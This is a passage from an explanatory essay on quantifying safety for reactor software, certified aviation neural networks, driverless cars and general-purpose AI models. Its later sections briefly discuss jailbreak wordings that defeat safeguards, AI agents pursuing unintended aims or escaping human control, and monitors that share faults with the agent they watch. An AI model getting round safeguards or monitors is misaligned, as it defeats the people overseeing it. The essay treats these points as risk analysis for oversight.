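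The NRC has been trying to fill this gap. Its *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (NUREG/CR-7313, June 2026) examines failure reports that plants sent to the regulator from 2016 to 2023 and the industry's own failure records from 1997 to 2023. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory separated hardware failures from software failures and looked at their causes, how people detected them, and how often the failures shut down a reactor. They recommend adding digital failures to the databases the NRC already uses for pumps and valves.

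Such records should improve estimates for individual components and reveal kinds of failure that analysts have overlooked. They are much less likely to establish how often a whole protection system fails when needed. If 95 reactors with identical software each had one real demand a year, they would take about 480 years to accumulate 46,000 demands. But the software differs from plant to plant, and operators change it.

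### From a proof to a probability

A risk calculation could take account of a proof by raising the estimated probability that the software has no faults, as in Littlewood and Rushby's method for two channels. For a single program, the probability of failure on a demand is the chance that the program is faulty multiplied by the chance that a faulty program fails on that demand. If assessors are 99% sure that a proved program has no faults, and expect a faulty one to fail once in 100 demands, the probability is 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^-4. Showing this by testing alone would take 46,000 tests. Justifying the 99% is again difficult, because nobody has records showing how often proofs turn out to be wrong. Regulators have therefore made little formal use of this method. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software gives credit for the specific evidence that a formal method produces, but uses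 statistical testing for a numerical estimate. In the United States, the refusal to accept lower probabilities based on design techniques would presumably apply to proofs as well, and the NRC staff maintain that nobody can ensure that a design is completely free of shared failures.

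## Learned components in aircraft and driverless cars

At Darlington, engineers could write a table for each routine in the shutdown software and compare the table with the requirements. Nobody can do this for a large neural network, a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a computer adjusted while processing examples. Aviation standards bodies plan to keep such software out of the functions whose failure would be most dangerous for now. Road regulators have let it drive cars without a human driver, and have not asked for a proof.

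### Why learned software does not fit the older rules

Developers of a camera system that recognizes runways train a neural network on many labelled images, because no engineer can write down, pixel by pixel, what a runway looks like in every kind of light. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, until its answers match the labels. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path as tasks that attract the aviation industry to this method.

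Under DO-178C, every piece of code should trace to a requirement. The code that runs a neural network is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions, which could be identical in a runway detector and a program that recognizes cats. The two would differ in their weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

Structural coverage also loses most of its value. Processing one image executes nearly every line of the code, so a single test could achieve almost complete coverage and reveal very little about how the network handles other images.

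The training data also serve as part of the specification. If the images include no snow-covered runways, the network may never learn to recognize them. A reviewer who read only the written requirement, "detect the runway", would not notice the omission.

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for American and European aviation, has worked on these problems since 2019. It began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, to establish why existing standards could not be relied on for AI.

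### What aviation plans to require

The committee's main product is a standard called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Its slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the seventh draft. Developers would treat the learned model and the data processing it needs as one component. The existing standards would still apply to the rest of the aircraft.

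The first edition would cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It would also exclude any component that needs a grade stricter than Level C, the grade for major failure conditions, so developers could not use it for a network whose error might crash the aircraft. The committee says this limit is meant to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

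EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has published guidance for machine learning that covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that work with one (Level 2). The guidance's counterpart to development assurance is "learning assurance", which would work roughly as follows for the runway detector.

The developer first defines the operating domain, such as daylight approaches to paved runways in visibility above a stated distance. The data must represent that whole domain and be correctly labelled, and the developer must keep the test images separate from the training images. The developer then provides evidence that the network generalises, meaning that it performs about as well on new images as on the training images. In service, a monitor should detect when the aircraft has left the operating domain or the network's output looks unreliable.

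The generalisation evidence is statistical, so the formula for failure-free tests applies. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one runway in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 independent test images without a miss. Frames from one approach to one runway are so alike that they count for little more than one test, so 17 minutes of video at 30 frames a second would not be enough, even though it contains more than 30,000 frames.

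In its slides, the committee treats a deployed model as software, which is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. But it also equates safety in machine learning with performing at set thresholds and accepting some errors. These positions are hard to reconcile, and the second is more realistic. A detector that misses one runway in 10,000 may have no bug that anyone could fix, so someone has to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

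Designers can partly work around the limit on criticality by adding a conventional backup. If a simple monitoring program compares the detector's output with the satellite position and hands control to the pilots when they disagree, safety can depend mostly on the monitor. This resembles the two-channel method that Littlewood and Rushby proposed, and engineers could try to prove the monitor correct. But a monitor that raises too many false alarms would make the detector useless.

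None of this was settled law in late 2026. EASA published its formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA's summary describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply this general framework to particular parts of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025).

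The joint standard has moved slowly too. Its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page had given a target of 31 December 2026. A later edition would cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

### ACAS Xu: proofs about small networks

The best-known success of formal proof with neural networks involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that the FAA developed. When another aircraft comes close, the system advises the drone to turn. The original design stored this advice in a table of about two gigabytes. Researchers proposed replacing the table with neural networks of a few megabytes.

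The prototype has 45 networks. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (2023) reports that each has 300 neurons, five inputs and five outputs. The inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system picks a network according to its previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height.

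#### What the tools prove

Researchers usually check ten properties. Each one specifies a region of inputs and requires the outputs to stay within a safe region, as *UR4NNV* (2024) explains. For example, if the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network must advise a turn. The requirement applies to all of the infinitely many combinations of distance, angle and speed in the region.

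A toy network with two neurons shows how such a proof works. Each neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input through otherwise. For an input x between −1 and 2, let the output be

y = max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x).

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 3. A quick method finds the range of each neuron separately. Each lies between 0 and 2, so the sum could be as high as 4, and the proof fails. An exact method splits the problem according to which neurons are active:

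- If x is below 0, y is 1 − x, which is at most 2.
- If x is between 0 and 1, y is exactly 1.
- If x is above 1, y is x, which is at most 2.

The requirement therefore holds. The exact method becomes slow because each neuron can be on or off, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90. Verification tools use quick bounds to rule out most patterns and split the problem into cases only where they must, but some problems still take too long. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family*, an exact analysis of one property timed out on three networks.

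#### The whole loop

A network can satisfy its properties and still let two aircraft collide, because the properties apply to one piece of advice at a time. The network might advise a drone to turn left and, a second later, to turn right. Each turn could be reasonable on its own, but together they could keep the drone on a collision course.

To rule this out, engineers have to model the drone, the other aircraft and the network's repeated advice as one system. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) presents a method for proving that such a system cannot reach an unsafe state within a given time.

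Bak and Tran (2022) found, in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, that the prototype was unsafe even under the favourable assumptions of perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice instantly and another aircraft that flies straight. They divided the possible positions and headings into small cells, then traced backwards from the cells in which the aircraft collide to find which earlier cells could lead there. By then the networks had been a standard test for verification tools for about five years, but most of that work had examined only single pieces of advice.

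The result is a success for formal methods because the analysis exposed a fault that proofs of the separate properties could not reveal. The result applies to an early prototype and doesn't show that the table-based design is unsafe.

#### What these proofs leave open

ACAS Xu suits formal proof unusually well because its inputs are five physical quantities. Engineers can describe a dangerous encounter as a range of distances, angles and speeds. For a system that uses camera images, they would have to define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, which nobody has done.

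Researchers therefore often prove something narrower about image networks, such as that changing every pixel of one photograph by up to 1% cannot change the network's answer. This is useful against small disturbances, but it gives no assurance about other photographs, or about the original if the network misread it.

Network size is another obstacle to proof. All 45 ACAS Xu networks together have 13,500 neurons, far fewer than the networks in a driverless car or a general-purpose AI model have. Faster tools may make it possible to prove properties of larger networks, but someone would still have to specify a property worth proving.

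### How driverless cars gained approval

Regulators of driverless cars mostly ask for a safety case, some tests and continued monitoring. The European Union's rules are more quantitative than most.

#### The European rules

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* requires manufacturers to show that a fully automated vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk", meaning it poses no more risk than a human-driven vehicle doing a similar job. Approval authorities assess the manufacturer's safety concept, audit its safety management and test the vehicle in the most relevant traffic situations.

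For some situations the regulation defines exactly which crashes the vehicle must avoid. If another car cuts in ahead, for example, the vehicle must avoid hitting it whenever the time left before a collision exceeds

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2.

Here v is the speed at which the vehicles are closing, β is the braking deceleration (6 metres per second squared for most vehicles), ρ is the 0.1 seconds needed to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the limit is

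1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds.

Engineers could try to prove that a braking program meets this rule. But the proof would have to assume that the vehicle had detected the other car, and the learned component usually performs that detection.

A footnote suggests an indicative probability target of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for European buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use other measures. Confirming the target with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, according to the formula for failure-free tests. The Union originally limited each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year, as Europalov records. If 1,500 vehicles each ran ten hours a day, they would take about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours. The manufacturer must therefore argue before approval that the vehicle will meet the target, even though confirming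 this would take years of service.

The limit on vehicle numbers keeps the harm small if that argument is wrong. The Commission lifted it first for automated valet parking, on 24 March 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). This was a sensible place to start because cars that park themselves move slowly in a confined area.

#### The United Nations rules

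In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving, in two versions. One is a regulation for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. The other is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada each decide whether to use. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both cover systems that perform the whole driving task under defined conditions, including those that may ask a person to take over.

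Manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main duties, including audited safety management, credible test environments, data recording and continuous monitoring. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on these processes than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the rules set no single performance figure.

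This leaves open who the competent and careful driver is. Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let a manufacturer use crash data from a chosen group of drivers, a description of good driving behaviour, or both, and would require it to explain its choice. A manufacturer and an authority could disagree considerably about the choice. Average crash rates include drunk and exhausted drivers, so a vehicle that matches the average may drive worse than a careful person.

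The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the type-approval regulation, numbered 185, on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect sooner, within about a month. China's own mandatory standard, published on 30 July 2026, will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

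The motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but described them as a beginning rather than "definitive validation of this technology".

#### Britain, America and the companies' own cases

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to set safety principles under which approved vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also makes a named company answerable for how each vehicle drives, which is the kind of accountability the National Research Council committee wanted for certified software. As of mid-2025, the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026.

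The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and some states, including California, require permits for driverless services. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, asked for comments on the UN template but did not commit to adopting it.

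American companies have often organized their evidence around UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020. It lists topics that a safety case for an autonomous product should address, such as perception errors, maintenance and misuse, and calls for independent assessment. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe any particular test.

Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, completed its safety case for a route between Dallas and Houston in April 2025 and then began driverless deliveries. No regulator had to approve the case first, so Aurora, which stood to profit from the launch, decided for itself whether the evidence was sufficient.

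### The mileage argument

Driving gives regulators something they lack for reactor software, a large record of how often humans fail at the same task. In 2013 Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, the fleet must drive

ln(20) ÷ (1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this calculation in 2016, when the figure seemed out of reach. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years.

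If one person dies, the fleet needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and if two die, it needs about 580 million. A stricter comparison also requires more miles. If careful drivers cause half as many deaths per mile as the average driver, the fleet needs 550 million miles without a death to show that it matches them.

#### Waymo's record

Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the calculation. This does not settle the question, because Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. The national death rate also includes motorways and country roads, while most of Waymo's driving has been in cities.

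The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
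| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over 271.3 million miles, and Waymo had about three. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference. With three crashes, we can be 95% confident that Waymo's true rate is below 0.03 per million miles, about a seventh of the human benchmark.

The human benchmark is less certain than Waymo's crash count because many human drivers never report minor crashes. Waymo therefore raises the human injury crash rate on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

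Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures, but it publishes the data so others can repeat the analysis. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception. Waymo's own comparison for Austin shows 84% fewer injury crashes, so the result for a single city can depend a good deal on which crashes are counted and which benchmark is used.

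### Why statistics worked on the road

Minor crashes are frequent enough to make statistical testing of a driverless fleet's safety feasible. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet needs to drive only about 800,000 miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. Showing the same for deaths requires nearly 350 times as many miles. Reactor protection systems have no comparable supply of minor accidents to test against.

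Estimating deaths from these smaller crashes assumes that driverless cars crash in the same ways as people, and Waymo's figures suggest that they don't. Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo had 95% fewer crashes between vehicles at intersections that set off an airbag, but only 41% fewer rear-end collisions that did. Rear-end collisions make up about 13% of airbag crashes in the human benchmark and over 40% of Waymo's. The ratio of deaths to minor crashes could therefore be quite different for Waymo, in either direction.

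Companies could also collect the evidence without exposing many people to an unproven system. They started with safety drivers, then removed them in limited areas, and expanded as the record grew. If a new fleet drove five million miles in its first year and was ten times as deadly as human drivers, it would cause about 0.5 deaths on average. The excess of minor crashes would probably reveal the problem long before the fleet grew large. This approach only works for hazards that harm a few people at a time, so an operator couldn't use it to learn how often a reactor melts down.

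Waymo decided to deploy before it had the crash record, however. It calls the record "retrospective validation" and relies on its safety case to decide whether the system is ready. It decided to carry its first passengers based on simulation, closed-course tests, supervised driving and its own judgement.

### Rare events and new software

Average crash rates can hide a dangerous response to an unusual situation. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then misjudged what had happened and tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. The fault had not shown up in the company's crash statistics because so few crashes involve someone trapped under the car.

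Some hazards may not appear in crash data. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past stopped school buses with flashing lights. A car could do this many times without hitting a child, so counting injuries would find the fault slowly and only after children had been hurt. Traffic-law violations and near misses provide earlier warnings, which is one reason the UN rules require monitoring as well as crash reports.

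A more basic problem is that Waymo drove the 271.3 million miles with many versions of its software. Under the strict conditions in IEC 61508 for evidence from past use, the count would restart at zero with each new version. A fleet that drove 20 million miles a month and received new software every month would accumulate only about 20 million miles on each version, far short of 275 million.

Adding the versions together is reasonable if each is at least as safe as the last. Companies test this by running new software through recorded and simulated situations before release. But retraining a network can change behaviour that nobody meant to alter. An update also reaches the whole fleet at almost the same time, so a faulty one is a common-cause failure, with thousands of cars making the same mistake.

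A regulator could demand a new approval for every update, but that would delay repairs, such as a correction for the school-bus fault. In a paper for a UN meeting in October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed oversight throughout a vehicle's life to avoid approving each updated model again. The evidence for a new version would then come mainly from the company's process for changing the software and how quickly its monitoring catches a mistake.

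## Numerical risk limits for general-purpose AI

Regulators can compare a driverless car with a human driver because both do the same job. A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can write software, explain chemistry or plan a purchase, so no single human job can serve as a benchmark. American states, the European Union and AI developers have nonetheless begun to define how much risk from such models is too much. As of late 2026, none of their main rules set that limit as a probability of catastrophe.

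### What the rules require

The most detailed requirement is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Code is voluntary, and a company may demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could start enforcing the Act's duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

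Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a developer divides each systemic risk into tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. For cyberattacks, a tier might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers decide how much risk is acceptable. But they must decide in advance, so they can't relax the limit to suit a model they are about to release.

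The Code also calls for developers to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. They may give these estimates in words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact".

The AI Act has separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must reduce the risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", and test the system against "probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. The provider would choose the threshold, which for the screening software could be a maximum error rate. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

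California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no limit on the probability of such an incident. The largest developers must publish a framework that explains their capability thresholds, and then follow it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, takes much the same approach. The version that legislators first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

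| Rule | Limit on the probability of harm | Capability threshold | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Optional | Required | Compare the model with the tiers, then decide whether to proceed |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only as a threshold for tests | None | Reduce risks until the remainder is acceptable |
| California | None | Required | Publish a framework and follow it |
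| New York | None | Required | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Company frameworks | None | Yes | Add safeguards when a model reaches the threshold |

In every row, the developer chooses the limit. The FAA, by contrast, sets the 10^-9 limit for airliners itself.

### The case for limiting risk directly

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes the fullest case for stating limits as a likelihood and severity of harm. It describes a model's capabilities as only a rough proxy for risk. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen is much more dangerous if anyone can use it than if only vetted laboratories can, but a capability threshold alone does not distinguish between the two situations.

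Risk thresholds also let a company compare hazards. A company might set one capability threshold for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons without noticing that the first allows five expected deaths a year and the second 500. If it measured both risks in expected deaths, it could see that it should spend more on biological safeguards. A risk threshold also leaves the company free to choose the cheapest safeguard that works. Committing to a limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

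Koessler and colleagues' main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. A limit on estimated risk also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes a low estimate easy to defend. They suggest that regulators could check the estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors and give each assessor only one part of the problem. One group might estimate how much a model helps terrorists acquire a pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it, so neither would know the overall risk estimate its answer leads to.

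They therefore recommend using the two kinds of threshold together. A company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then builds a risk model, which traces the paths from an AI model's capabilities to harm, and uses this to help set capability thresholds. Day-to-day decisions rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because companies can test whether a model has reached them.

Suppose a company will accept a yearly chance of one in 100,000 that its AI helps someone kill a thousand people. Its analysts think that ten groups a year would attempt such an attack. They also think that an AI able to correct mistakes in laboratory work would raise each group's chance of success by one in 1,000. The added risk is about

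10 × 0.001 = 0.01 per year,

a thousand times the limit. The company would then treat skill at correcting laboratory mistakes as a capability threshold, and would need safeguards that reduce the risk a thousandfold before releasing a model that had it.

Until the estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform these decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeded a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. The NRC uses its core-damage goal in much the same way.

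### Numbers borrowed from other industries

Koessler and colleagues do not propose a figure for AI. They give an example of a limit, that AI must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points, but do not specify X or Y. They also survey other regulators' figures, which include the FAA's 10^-9 per flight hour and a British nuclear limit. Under the British limit, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 10^-4 and broadly acceptable below 10^-6. Many regulators have settled on 10^-6 per year for the risk to an individual, possibly by copying each other.

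Limits vary much more for large accidents. For an event that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from 10^-6 to 10^-11 per year. British rules for transporting dangerous substances allow 10^-6, which is a thousand times the frequency deemed unacceptable under Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. An AI regulator that wanted to copy an established figure would therefore first have to explain why AI is more comparable to the activity that figure covers than to activities with different limits.

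Shipping regulators set risk limits based on economic benefit. They used company revenues to estimate how much benefit aviation provides for each death it causes, then applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this method would work for AI, because revenues may not capture benefits such as scientific discoveries.

An AI regulator that borrows a limit from another industry would also have to specify which risks it covers and over what period. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 × 10^-6 each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced them with a single limit of 10^-4, about the sum of the three. If an AI regulator gave ten developers a yearly limit of 10^-4 each, the public could face a total risk of 10^-3 per year. A yearly limit would suit companies' planning, but terrorists might take several years to build a weapon with an AI's help.

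The risk an AI model adds is also hard to determine because it depends on what the model is compared with. If five companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can argue, perhaps correctly, that its own adds almost no risk because the other four are available, even if the five together have doubled the risk.

Experts discussed the borrowed figures at the AI Action Summit, where the British government's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought AI companies together with people from aviation and nuclear power. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that some participants distrusted the comparison because AI systems are new and constantly changing, which leaves few past incidents to learn from, and because they are general-purpose, which makes it hard to foresee how people will use them. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began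 to discuss numerical limits.

That reply is partly right. American regulators were debating a core-damage goal by 1980, only five years after the first full calculation of a reactor's risk. But engineers already had failure records for pumps and valves, and they agreed on what a melted core was. AI analysts have no equivalent set of parts, and no single type of accident that represents most of the danger.

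### SaferAI's cyber risk models

Cyberattacks are probably the easiest risk to start with, because criminals already carry out many of them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models for nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable governments.

#### How they produce a number

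Each model multiplies four factors to estimate the damage per year:

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The team first used crime statistics, case studies and advice from specialists to estimate these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help. They then estimated how each would change as AI improved.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 groups each attempt 20 ransomware attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly damage is $20 million. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to 30, the success rate to 8% and the cost per success to $250,000, the yearly damage rises to $72 million. That is 3.6 times as high, although none of the four factors has doubled.

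The probability that an attack succeeds depends on a chain of steps, such as getting into a network, moving through it and encrypting the files, all of which must succeed. With five steps that each succeed 55% of the time, about 5% of attacks succeed. Raising each step's success rate to 60% brings this to about 8%.

The team used two sets of test tasks to connect these factors with a particular AI model. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them. Specialists estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

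Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario. They gave estimates with ranges, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. For the other scenarios, the team used language models to simulate experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers. A computer then drew thousands of random combinations of values from all the ranges to produce a distribution of total damage.

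#### Results and uncertainty

In the models, the best AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The risk rose significantly further for an AI that could reliably solve every task. All four factors contributed to the increase. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than for probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. They also varied more for harder tasks, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable AI. The language models gave similar probabilities to the human experts but often predicted smaller increases in the quantities. Their estimates also showed less uncertainty, especially for advanced AI, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the simulated experts may share the same mistakes.

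Multiplying uncertain estimates increases the uncertainty. Suppose each of the four factors in the ransomware example could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the total could be off by a factor of about nine, which gives a range of $8 million to $650 million. If the experts are too optimistic or too pessimistic about all four, the factor is 3^4 = 81, and the range runs from under $1 million to nearly $6 billion. A legal limit of $100 million would fall inside both ranges.

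Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at present. They still think the figures are worth publishing, because experts who disagree about a number can trace the disagreement to a particular factor, which they can't do with a word like "moderate".

#### Objections to the models

The choice of tests is an obvious weakness. Neither set measures how well an AI deceives people, though several scenarios depend on deception, so the team had to extrapolate from hacking tasks. Also, once models solve every task in a test, it can't distinguish a dangerous model from a far more dangerous one. The best Claude models went from solving about 20% of Cybench to 60% within 2025.

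Cybercrime is also hard to predict. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites scarce data, rapid change, attacks that spread between connected systems, and attackers who adapt to new defences. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use all of an AI's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by using a model that has none. This assumption is cautious, but because of it, a company couldn't use the result to show how much its safeguards help.

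The result is also an average in dollars, so it does not measure how often a catastrophe would occur. An average of $100 million a year could come from thousands of small frauds or from one $10 billion attack per century. The FAA and the NRC set limits for rare disasters. Attacks on power or water systems could also kill people.

I would not dismiss the exercise for these reasons.

The Reactor Safety Study had a similar weakness, but engineers kept its methods and improved them. The NRC still took more than a decade to adopt numerical goals.

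### From a yearly limit to a single query

Testing an AI model against a limit on catastrophes requires a unit that testers can count. The unit is flight hours for airliners and demands for reactor protection systems. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a query.

Suppose a regulator borrowed the NRC's 10^-4 per year as the limit on catastrophes from one AI model, and people sent that model 10^12 queries a year, or about 2.7 billion a day. Spread evenly, the limit is

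10^-4 ÷ 10^12 = 10^-16 per query.

Showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 × 10^16 queries, by the formula for failure-free tests. A laboratory that ran a million queries every second would need about 950 years. At a hundredth of a cent each, the queries would cost $3 trillion. A program would have to judge the answers, and even if it raised only one false alarm per trillion, people would have to investigate 30,000 false alarms.

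The even spread is also unrealistic, because a request for a soup recipe carries almost none of the risk. A better calculation looks only at dangerous requests. Suppose 10,000 queries a year come from people who want help with a weapon of mass destruction, the safeguards fail on a fraction q of them, and one harmful answer in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes per year is

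10^4 × q × 10^-4 = q.

The safeguards meet the limit if they fail on no more than one dangerous request in 10,000. Showing this takes about 30,000 tests, fewer than Nuclear Electric would have needed for its original target at Sizewell B.

The calculation is feasible only because two of its three figures are guesses. If one harmful answer in 100 led to a catastrophe, the safeguards could fail on only one request in a million, and testers would need three million tests. The tests also have to resemble what attackers will do. If someone publishes a wording that always defeats the safeguards, q rises to 1 and, under the original guesses, the expected frequency becomes one catastrophe a year, 10,000 times the limit.

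Some dangers can arise without a query from the public. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, considers whether the company's AI might act on aims that nobody intended. For some forms of this problem, it judges catastrophic harm less likely from outside use than from use inside the company. An AI agent working there for days on a single query makes thousands of decisions, so a per-query limit would provide very little information about its risk.

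### Missing records, shared faults and new models

Better records could replace some of the guesses. Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, which could serve the same purpose as minor crashes did for Waymo. This could work for cybercrime, where small attacks are common. It is less promising for an AI that escapes human control, since a harmless early incident may have different causes from a disaster. The information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in infrastructure.

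Attackers create a further difficulty because they search for the rare inputs that cause failures, as they do with smart cards. Developers can respond by paying people to attack their safeguards and revising the estimate as new attack methods appear. The estimate would show how well the safeguards resist known attacks over a short period, which is still useful for deciding whether to keep a model on sale.

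Copies of one AI model also share its faults. All of them may mishandle the same unusual request, so a million copies do not provide a million independent pieces of evidence. The problem is worse when one copy checks another. Suppose an AI agent takes a dangerous action once in 1,000 tasks and the monitor overlooks one such action in 1,000. If the two errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in a million tasks. If the monitor is a copy of the agent and misses 10% of its dangerous actions because of shared faults, one gets through about once in 10,000 tasks.

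Developers can reduce this dependence by using a different model as the monitor, or by using ordinary software to block the agent's access to dangerous tools. Two models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes, so the software block is easier to justify.

Finally, a new model may behave differently from the one that produced the evidence. Murray and colleagues partly address this by linking risk to test scores instead of to a particular model. An analyst can then test the next model and look up the corresponding risk. This saves time, but it assumes that the new model's scores mean the same thing as the old one's and that the tests are still hard enough to tell models apart.

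### Who estimates and who checks

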